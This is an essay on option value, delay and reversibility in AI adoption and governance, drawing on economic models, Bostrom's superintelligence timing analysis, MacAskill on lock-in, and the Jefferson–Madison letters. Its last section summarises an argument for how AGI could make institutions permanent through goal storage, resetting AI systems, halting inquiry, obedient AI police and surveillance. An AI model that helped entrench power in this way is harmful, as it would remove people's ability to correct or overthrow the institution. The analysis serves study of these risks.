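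A technology that improves faster should start to be adopted earlier but spread more slowly and finish later. It should start earlier because its early benefits are larger. With these numbers, the first sector should switch after about 9 years if the technology improves by 3.8% a year, but only after about 18 years if it improves by 2.6%. It should spread more slowly partly because its potential damage grows as fast as its capabilities, and partly because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

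The paradox depends on large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement favours more adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes the best delay longer.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore the damage to others. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For instance, a social media platform could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A tax at the same rate in every sector can slow adoption but cannot correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a rule that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while leaving other sectors free to adopt it. They prove that some version of this rule is always better than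 no regulation. They call it a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised exemption for a few applicants.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts, because they come from chosen values for quantities that nobody has measured well. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most important assumption for the option-value argument is that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this assumption by arguing that many misuses become apparent before a technology is widespread.

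### Harms that appear only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces that assumption. In its two-period model, if a technology is harmful, the probability that society finds out equals the share of society that has adopted it, so society learns nothing if nobody uses it.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but costs 4 in each period if the technology is harmful, and the two periods count equally. Without learning, a planner should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt fully, discover the truth, and stop if the news is bad. When the probability of harm is μ, this is worth

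(1 − 4μ) + (1 − μ) = 2 − 5μ

The planner should therefore adopt whenever the probability of harm is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, the planner expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to find out whether the technology is safe.

If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use should lead optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With a 20% probability of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who can learn should begin at about two-thirds of full adoption. With a 26% probability, the first planner would adopt nothing, while the second should begin at just under half.

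Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which tests reveal harm without any public use. He compares each case with what the planner would do if learning were impossible.

| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| Through tests without use | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

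Acemoglu and Lensman's recommendation of delay belongs in the bottom right of the table. The row that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks tests work well when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a trial but change people's behaviour once millions use it.

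Developers can test whether an AI agent follows spending limits before any law recognises it as a company's manager. But laboratory tests can't show whether banks will lend to a company managed by an agent, or whether dishonest owners will use such a company to avoid liability. Gans's argument is strongest for questions like these, and it supports a small, reversible trial more clearly than general adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing.

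In Gans's model, the planner always survives the first period and can use what it has learned in the second. But if the first clear sign of harm is itself a catastrophe, learning by acting produces the evidence too late. The planner also needs an alternative to switch to. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military priorities shaped early reactor designs and left safer or more efficient ones undeveloped. He therefore recommends funding several approaches to AI, even if one is far ahead.

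A pilot may be worth running even if it reveals nothing about the technology. In Tewari's model, a pilot increases what a firm can do later, for example by teaching staff to prepare data and check an AI system's work. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of this added ability exceeds the pilot's cost. In one illustration, where a system installed today would capture a fifth of later technical progress, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate installation −0.098. If the system captured four-fifths, immediate installation would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice.

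In Tewari's model, the pilot gains value only if its lessons still apply after the system being tested is replaced. A firm that learns the quirks of one AI system may have to start again with the next. A state that runs a trial of AI companies faces the same risk. Officials who learn how to audit an agent's decisions can use that skill again, but what they learn about one agent's behavior may not apply to its replacement. Tewari assumes that the firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach, so the model shows the value of preparation but not of discovery.

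### Rivals who may act first

The holder of an ordinary financial option can wait without worrying that someone else will use it, but a property developer who leaves a site empty may lose tenants to a competitor who builds across the street. Steven Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, showed that this kind of competition makes each firm invest earlier. As the number of competitors grows, the extra return that firms require for giving up the option to wait falls towards zero, and the simple net present value rule becomes roughly right again.

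States that compete for company registrations may be in a similar position. Delaware earns fees and taxes from the companies registered there, and another state or country could offer a legal form for AI companies first. In the example, this threat raises q, the probability that the opportunity disappears.

But history gives some reason to think q is not very high. Wyoming created the first American limited liability company in 1977, and Delaware did not follow until 1992. Delaware still became a leading home for such companies, helped by its courts and experienced lawyers. A rival that goes first also produces evidence, so if Argentina allows AI companies, Delaware can wait and learn from Argentina's experience.

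Being overtaken by another state also affects Delaware differently from everyone else. If a company registers in Nevada instead, Delaware loses the fees, but the company still exists and its customers still benefit. A state may therefore hurry because it fears losing registrations, whether or not the country benefits.

AI laboratories face a more dangerous version of this problem. Suppose releasing a powerful system now is worth 22 to a laboratory, and waiting to learn more is worth 60 unless a rival takes the market first. If the chance of that is 80%, waiting is worth only 12 (20% of 60), so the laboratory releases the system. A rival with the same figures does the same, even though both would do better if each could rely on the other to wait. A laboratory that waits alone also remains exposed to any disaster its rival causes. This is why proposals to slow AI development usually ask all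 leading developers to stop together. For example, the 2023 open letter that Gans quotes called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors.

Such an agreement makes waiting valuable to the laboratories again, but it does not remove the harms of delay for everyone else.

### What delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used deliberately conservative assumptions to estimate how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

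Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, though these numbers appear to support developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of what a civilisation could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so on this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

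The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will exist anyway, extinction is terrible because it kills those people, not because it prevents future generations. Delay is then much worse, because people alive today will die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

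Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, carries out that comparison for AI systems far more capable than humans. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If their risk of death stayed at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, would therefore increase their life expectancy if

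(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever the risk, x, is below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend average remaining life to 1,400 years. If the extension were only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom's next model adds a third option to launching now and never launching, which is to launch later, when the system may be safer. The table below gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when future years of life count as much as present ones. The left column shows the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

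| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a short wait because the risk soon becomes small. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, every delay in that row still leaves about a 19% chance that everyone dies. At that point, another year of research would improve the odds of survival by a little over 2%, but about 2.5% of people would die while waiting for it.

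Several changes to the assumptions lengthen the wait. If people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once. A medical breakthrough that did not need superintelligence would also mean that people lose less by waiting. But if life after launch were also much better than life today, discounting could favour an earlier launch, because people would be impatient to begin that better life.

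Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study the finished system directly. In his models, the best course for many settings is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before release. He also warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

When Bostrom adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date. This is quasi-option value applied to the decision of when to launch. Bostrom notes that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which is the same condition as the fourth premise of the option-value argument.

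Critics have objected both to the recommendation and to what the model counts. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, so his concern includes people alive today. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader pointed out that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and do not want the world to end. The respondent agreed, but added that concern for one's children favours waiting while concern for parents favours speed.

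*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* supports accepting far less risk, but it still suggests that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept more.

The most important omission in Bostrom's 2026 paper is everyone who might live later. He states this openly and says that an analysis including them would need separate work. For people alive today, it may be reasonable to stop waiting while there is still a 19% risk of extinction. But if future generations count equally, his 2003 calculation implies that removing one percentage point of that risk would be worth a delay longer than all of human history.

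## The ethical case for leaving choices to later, better-informed people

No safety test can show how much weight decisions about delay should give to people who may never exist, because that is a moral question. Similarly, a legislature might know exactly how AI systems work and what every possible law would do, and still not know whether those systems' interests matter morally. If it wrongly denied them legal rights and made that decision permanent, nobody could correct the error.

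Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is valuable or right, as opposed to what will happen. Even specialists admit to a great deal of it. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who has written much of the recent work on keeping moral questions open, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

### Permanent choices and moral error

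The two-period calculation still works when the uncertainty is moral, if X stands for the value of a permanent law according to whichever moral view is correct. But the numbers are harder to defend than estimates of profits or injuries. One moral view may count only human welfare and another the welfare of trillions of AI systems, and there is no agreed way to convert one measure into the other. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) discusses this problem and argues that when populations are large, theories that put no upper limit on value overwhelm the others.

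It is also less clear how the information would arrive. Legislators can learn about AI companies by observing them. If moral views improve, they do so through argument and experience, and nobody can say when. MacAskill's case that they will improve rests largely on history. In *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he observes that every generation has had people who were confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) calls it "extraordinarily unlikely" that the present generation is the first to get everything right (quoted in Giving What We Can's *Book review*).

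MacAskill said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people would now look back on the result as moral progress. A mistaken value can therefore be harder to detect than a mistaken fact, because people who grow up with it learn to approve of it. But the example also counts against simply trusting later generations. They will probably reject some of today's values whether they have learned something or merely changed, so judging whether they know better also requires knowing how they reached their views.

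Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if people are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Because the ability should improve, the argument does not favour keeping everything as it is. A society that banned all experiments in how to live could still change its laws, but it would have fewer ways of finding out which changes to make.

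Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, develops this idea in *The precipice*, arguing that humanity should first reach a place of safety "where existential risk is low and stays low", then undertake a "long reflection", and only afterwards set about achieving its potential (quoted in *What is existential security*). MacAskill, who has promoted the idea with Ord, describes the long reflection as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. Like Bostrom in 2003, Ord thinks the share of the universe lost to delay is too small to justify haste.

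The long reflection would require someone to stop impatient countries and companies from making permanent choices while everyone else was still thinking, and people might later wish they could undo a body powerful enough to do that for centuries. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one version of what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares a society aiming for viatopia to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes "preserving optionality" and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. These two aims can conflict, since some protections for later choice may have to be permanent.

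MacAskill's account of lock-in also includes a case that the difficulty of reversal describes poorly. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects to defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape, because the people in power may be able to change society but never want to. For example, a dictator might be able to end a dictatorship with one order, while everyone else would find it extremely hard to end. MacAskill prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run future, previously very uncertain, narrows to a much smaller set of likely outcomes.

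People can respond to this danger by postponing lock-in or by trying to improve what gets locked in. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives examples of both, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and a wider distribution of power in the institutions that will govern advanced AI. If lock-in is coming anyway, MacAskill wants the values that guide it to be open-minded and "morally exploratory", as his book puts it in a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). This position is not neutral, because openness and flexibility are values too, as Stein suggests in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*. A religious community that believes it already knows the truth, for example, has little reason to want the question left open.

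### Laws made by the dead

Consent is a reason to keep institutions reversible even if nobody has made a mistake. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a period such as 20 years unless they are renewed. He cites a letter that Thomas Jefferson wrote in September 1789, while the French were drafting a constitution.

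*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a thing and take the profit from it, as *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* explains. Jefferson argues that a man has no natural right to bind his land to pay his debts after his death, because if he could, he might use up the income of several generations to come. A society has no more rights than its members have together, so a generation cannot bind its successors either.

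Jefferson estimated how long a generation lasts from a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society with constant births in which people died at the ages in the table. Half of the people aged 21 or over at any given moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. So about 19 years after a law is passed, most of the adults who could have agreed to it are dead. Jefferson concluded that all constitutions, laws and public debts should lapse at that point, and that enforcing them any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

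Under Jefferson's rule, a constitution expires after a set number of years, however good it is. That number depends on how long people live, so it would be higher today. If superintelligence extended lives to 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes, the founders of an institution could claim a majority for centuries, and the rule would do little for anyone born after them.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations are free because they can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that this would be true only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests lead legislators astray. He concluded that a law that expires is easier to control than one that has to be repealed. In the option-value argument, these political obstacles are part of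 what makes a choice hard to reverse.

Madison replied five months later in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He thought the living could claim the earth only in its natural state. Earlier generations had improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts also benefit later people, as when a country borrows to repel an invasion and spares its descendants from conquest. Nineteen years may be too short to repay such a loan. Madison's test for these obligations was whether the burdens on the living exceed the advances they received. By that test, a costly safety agency that prevents a lasting disaster could fairly bind people who never voted for it.

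Madison's practical objections were stronger still. If every law lapsed, most property rights would vanish unless the legislature renewed them in time. People who wanted to restore the old distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. A constitution that expired regularly would lose the respect that comes with age, and the country might be left without a government.

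Madison also argued that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a bad law make it hard to renew a good one, since a faction that can block one vote can block the other. Expiry therefore replaces the risk that a bad law survives with the risk that a good law lapses, and the better default depends on which would do more damage. For a law on AI companies, Jefferson's argument is stronger in the first years, when few people rely on the law, and Madison's is stronger once thousands of contracts depend on it.

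Madison answered the problem of consent by arguing that people tacitly assent to established laws when they do not object. He pointed out that majority rule also rests on tacit assent, because nobody asks each person who comes of age to accept it. But silence is evidence of consent only where people can object safely and with some chance of success. Even Madison wanted Congress to recognise Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb" on the burdens that the living might impose on their successors, though he had little hope that Congress would do so.

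Temporary terms can also make it easier to win consent from people alive now. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years after that. According to MacAskill, countries other than the United States were persuaded to join partly because the first agreements were temporary.

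### The value of having a choice

Neither letter explains what people gain from being able to choose, beyond escaping other people's decisions. The economist David Kreps supplied one answer in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which studies people who pick a menu now and a dish later. In standard theory, a menu is worth as much as its best dish, so someone who prefers steak to chicken gains nothing from a menu with both. Kreps allowed for people who would rather have both on the menu than either alone. He proved that if their preferences meet some consistency conditions, they behave as if they were unsure of their own future tastes and valued a menu M at

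V(M) = Σₛ max u(d, s), taking the best dish d in M for each s

Here s is a possible future taste, and u(d, s) is how much the person would like dish d with that taste. The likelihood of each taste is already part of u, so we can't use the theorem to infer how probable the person thinks each taste is.

The formula works like the one for waiting and learning, with tastes in place of facts. Suppose a country must choose between two AI regimes, and its citizens are equally likely to end up preferring either. The regime they prefer will be worth 10 to them and the other 4. Committing to either regime now is worth 7 on average, while choosing once they know their preference is worth 10. But the people in Kreps's model learn what they will want, which may be no better than what they want now. His theorem therefore supports flexibility but doesn't show that it leads to moral progress.

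The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that choice matters even to people who know exactly what they will choose. In *Freedom of Choice* (1988), he compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten, and choosing not to eat is part of what fasting is. Similarly, citizens who keep a constitution they could replace have a freedom that the subjects of an irremovable ruler lack, even if the two constitutions are identical and never change. Quasi-option value is zero when nothing anyone might learn would change the decision, so it does not include this benefit.

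For Sen, freedom depends partly on how good a person's options are, so having more of them is not always better. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) that anyone who accepts three simple and apparently reasonable axioms must measure freedom by counting options. Sen rejected that measure because three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three good ones. If a country could replace its AI regime only with worse ones, its citizens would have little freedom in this sense, however many replacements there were.

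### Whether later people will use the option

Consent and freedom can be reasons to leave choices to later people even if those people choose badly. The argument from moral uncertainty holds only if later people know better, care about what they know, agree enough to act, and have the power to do so.

*Beyond Existential Risk* warns that people may never work out what is right, may work it out and not care, or may be unable to act on it because of earlier decisions. A dictator might avoid moral inquiry for fear of being persuaded. Moral progress may also depend on new generations that think for themselves. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If people could choose the preferences of their successors, whether AI systems or children, they might remove this source of progress.

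The legislature's repealable law shows how quickly an option can lose value. With a reversal cost of 10, that law was worth 66 and the permanent one 22, so the power to repeal was worth 44. This assumed that the later legislature would always repeal a failed law. Suppose instead that it does so only if all four conditions hold. Each probability in the table is the chance that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones do.

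| Probability of each condition | Probability that all four hold | Value of the power to repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 44 |
| 90% | 66% | 29 |
| 80% | 41% | 18 |
| 50% | 6% | 3 |

*Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world government that would eliminate a 1% chance of terrorists causing human extinction with biological weapons. Its permanent authoritarian control would also make the future 5% less valuable, so creating it would be a mistake. If later people could dissolve it once the danger had passed, before it did much harm, creating it would be right as long as the chance that they would do so was above 80%. If that depended on four conditions, a 90% chance of each would be too low, because the four chances multiply to about 66%. A 95% chance of each would be just enough, at about 81%.

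Even an accurate average can be misleading, because people may be least likely to use the option where they need it most. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to the common argument that people who are unsure whether the future will be good should keep civilisation going, because their descendants can still end it, whereas extinction is final. It argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably lack the ability or the motivation to stop it, because a world whose people could reflect carefully and act together would be unlikely to be so terrible.

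A numerical example shows the force of the objection. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a careful future, in which a mistaken regime causes a loss of 10 unless people correct it, which they do 90% of the time. There is a 20% chance of a reckless future, in which the loss is 400 and people correct the mistake only 5% of the time. People therefore correct the mistake 73% of the time, but this prevents only about 11 of the 88 they would expect to lose without any correction, or 13%.

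Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the post quotes, add that the option of leaving decisions about settling space to later generations is worth little even in good futures. They argue that people unselfish enough to forgo settling space for moral reasons would probably settle it fairly well anyway, and that most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than people today.

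The main reply is that the objection reduces option value without eliminating it. Lukas Gloor, another critic quoted in the post, thinks option value still makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after long and careful reflection, but better-informed people could reduce it. They might also learn things that change which outcomes seem worst.

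The objection is also strongest if nearly all the harm lies in futures under cruel or indifferent rulers. But choices about corporate law or licensing for AI developers can go wrong in less dramatic ways, under governments that want to fix the problem and sometimes can. In the example, if the loss in the reckless future were 20 instead of 400, later corrections would prevent about 62% of the expected loss.

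Finally, what people do now partly determines how good later decision-makers will be. The post recommends more work on how well the future goes if humanity survives, but it does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction. Protecting elections, courts and a free press may therefore preserve more option value than adding a repeal clause, because these institutions make it more likely that somebody will use such a clause.

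Another objection is that later people may use their freedom to make things worse, which a reader of the post called "option disvalue". The proof that quasi-option value is never negative assumes that whoever decides later has the same aims and more knowledge, so it doesn't cover successors with different aims. Suppose a good law is worth 50, and a later legislature has a 10% chance of replacing it with one worth 80, a 10% chance of replacing it with one worth −20, and otherwise keeps it. Leaving the law open to change then has an expected value of 46, compared with 50 for making it permanent. MacAskill sees the appeal of this reasoning and asks whether people would want to risk a later fascist takeover, but he also points out that fascists could use the same argument to protect their own regime against democracy. Anyone who finds the argument convincing needs a reason to trust their own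 values that their opponents could not equally give for theirs.

### Who holds the option

In the two-period model, the same legislature makes both decisions. In real institutions, the people who can revise an arrangement are often a small part of those who live under it. A company's board may be able to rewrite its safety policy at any meeting, for example, while the people its AI systems might harm have no power to change it. MacAskill expects this problem to arise for any project that builds superintelligence. He thinks the most obvious design would give the project's governing board final authority over the system, including over changes to the constitution it follows. The board could then amend the constitution easily, but nearly everyone else governed by it would have no way to do so.

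Delaware's draft raises the question on a smaller scale. The legislature could amend the law, and owners could dissolve their companies. Customers and creditors in other states could do neither, and they do not vote in Delaware elections, so a clause that makes the law easy to change gives them no direct say in whether it changes.

The long reflection has the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide whose arguments count and when it ends. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* objects that MacAskill neglects the importance of individual conscience and that the views of people alive today are "a drop in the bucket" in his overall position. If a few philosophers or officials reflected on everyone's behalf, their conclusions might be correct, but nobody else would have consented to them.

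The economic calculation gives an option the same value whoever holds it, provided they use it equally well, so a small expert committee with sole power to revise the rules could score as highly as an elected parliament. Jefferson's and Sen's arguments give the people bound by the rules a claim to take part in revising them, even if the committee would choose better. Moral uncertainty also requires protecting dissent and unfamiliar ways of life. If a regime suppresses them, later legislators might never hear a good reason to repeal its laws, even if the laws are easy to repeal. These considerations have no obvious price, so two legislators could agree on every probability and cost in the calculation and still disagree about how much to give up today so that people who cannot yet vote will have a say.

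## What makes institutions hard to undo

In the legislature's example, a repealable law was better than waiting as long as its reversal cost, c, stayed below 25. The example used an invented value for c. For a real institution, c depends on what people do after the law passes, and most of what they do raises it.

### How arrangements take hold

People who gain from an arrangement organise to defend it. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting US Social Security pensions for people who retired early, starting the following January. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to condemn the idea before the end of May. The political scientist Paul Pierson, who studied Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's efforts to shrink the welfare state, explained that such cuts fail because they take a lot from each recipient and save each taxpayer very little, so recipients fight harder. Congress did raise the pension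 age in 1983, but only for people who turned 62 in 2000 or later.

People may make investments that depend on an arrangement even if it doesn't benefit them directly. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Pierson describes processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. He takes four causes from the economist Brian Arthur: setting up an alternative is expensive, people get better at what they already do, a system is worth more when others use it too, and people choose what they expect others to choose.

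Pierson illustrates the effect with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, again and again. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from a half to two-thirds. After a hundred draws, one more ball barely changes the mix, which settles at a proportion that nobody could have predicted. Small early events can therefore decide an outcome that even large later events change little.

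During the Second World War, the American government limited wages but let employers offer health insurance instead of higher pay, and a 1954 tax law confirmed that workers would owe no tax on it. Hospitals, insurers and unions then organised themselves around insurance through work. Roughly half of Americans still get it that way, decades after the wage controls ended. Pierson thinks politics corrects historical accidents like this less well than markets do, partly because politicians seldom stay in office long enough to get credit for slow reforms.

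Formal rules can also give opponents of change a veto. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, every state had to agree to an amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked an import tax that Congress had proposed to pay its war debts, and four years later New York blocked a revised version. The framers of the 1787 Constitution ignored the rule and declared that nine states would be enough. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) therefore counts it as a replacement of the Articles, not an amendment. A veto makes lawful change harder, but under enough pressure people may change the institution unlawfully.

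Laws can become harder to undo when the procedures for reversing them are restricted. Some US states let citizens change the law by popular vote. Matsusaka (2025), in *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955-2024*, found that state legislatures proposed four amendments restricting such votes for every one expanding them. Many of these proposals may have failed, and he found little evidence that legislators made them to protect particular policies. Still, anyone relying on a future referendum to undo a law should consider whether referendums will still be available.

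Reform is also harder when those it would affect can leave. In the 1890s New Jersey attracted many of the largest American companies with a permissive corporate law. In 1913, at Governor Woodrow Wilson's urging, it passed seven acts against monopolies, and companies increasingly registered in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the acts within a few years but never regained its lead. The threat of leaving is strongest where moving takes only paperwork, as it does for a company's registration, and much weaker for a factory or a data centre.

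Finally, the skills and organisations that the alternative needs may disappear. When the United States began refurbishing one of its nuclear warheads in the 2000s, officials found that they no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank. Their predecessors had kept few records, and most of the experts had left. Engineers spent years rebuilding the process, then discovered that the original product had depended on an impurity nobody had known about. In 1995 Congress closed an organisation that advised it on science, the Office of Technology Assessment, by cutting off its funding. The law that created the office stayed in force, so Congress could have reopened it by funding it again, but it did not do so in the next quarter-century.

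### Control before knowledge

The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will need controlling. By the time the effects are plain, people have built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. He cites a Royal Commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Changing course would have been cheap then, but by the time people understood smog and congestion, they had built whole cities for cars.

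Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies and policies whose mistakes they could detect quickly and correct easily, rather than try harder to predict their effects. This advice is close to the option-value argument. The dilemma is that the reversal cost rises while the government is still learning. Suppose c is 10 when the legislature passes its repealable law and rises by 3 a year. It reaches 25 after five years, so the law is better than waiting only if the legislature will learn the truth before then.

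The reversal cost c does not always rise over time, however. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before governments agreed in 1987 to limit them, and the prospect of workable substitutes made that agreement easier. Research on alternatives can lower c even while people become more dependent on the existing arrangement.

### How AI might enforce an institution's goals

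All these mechanisms work through people, who die, change their minds and sometimes disobey. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove those limits. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that extremely durable institutions would be feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to build one. Their argument has five steps:

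1. The institution records its goals in detail. A written constitution leaves gaps for later judges to fill. With AGI, the founders could store whole AI minds that had learned what they meant, and later officials could ask those minds about new cases.
2. The record survives. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 0.001%. Keeping copies all over the world protects them from local disasters.
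3. AI systems carry out the goals. This requires the founders to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. They would need only a fairly easy version of the solution, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution could afford slow, expensive methods.
4. The institution stops its goals from drifting. It could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state and use fresh copies to check those that had learned more. It could also keep them away from arguments that changed their values, if necessary by halting philosophical inquiry altogether.
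5. The institution defeats its challengers. If it began with uncontested military and economic power, it could run more loyal AI systems than there are people, and watch for anyone building a rival force.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They consider natural disasters a minor threat, citing an estimate that these have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending human civilisation this century. If that risk stayed constant, an institution exposed to it would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An institution made of computers should do better because it would not need harvests.

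They also ask why past regimes fell and argue that AI could remove each cause. For instance, a world government would have no foreign invaders, and AI rulers would not age. But ageing may matter less than it seems. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which dictators who did not age would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

A government's independence from human supporters may matter more. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup by communist hardliners collapsed within days. A government whose police and army were obedient AI systems could not fall in that way. This part of the argument also applies to much less ambitious institutions, since even a local agency is harder to stop if none of its staff can refuse an order.

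The last step is probably the weakest, because it assumes that the institution already has uncontested power. No state has ever had such power over the whole world, and a rival with comparable AI systems could still overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues reply that world government has been technologically possible only recently, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. They need to show only that most of the world's powers could set up such an institution if they agreed to. This condition makes the claim less likely to be wrong, but also less informative about what will happen.

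They are less sure about aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned than about storage or defence. They know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible, but cannot rule out every source of drift. Majority voting among copies of an AI system removes random errors, but it does not help if the same argument misleads every copy. A single software flaw might also spread through a centralised system. They name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control such an institution would need.

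Surveillance might be expensive as well. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output per person. Past declines of between 6-fold and 300-fold a decade suggest that the cost will fall. At those rates, it would be between about $300 and $15,000 a year after ten years.

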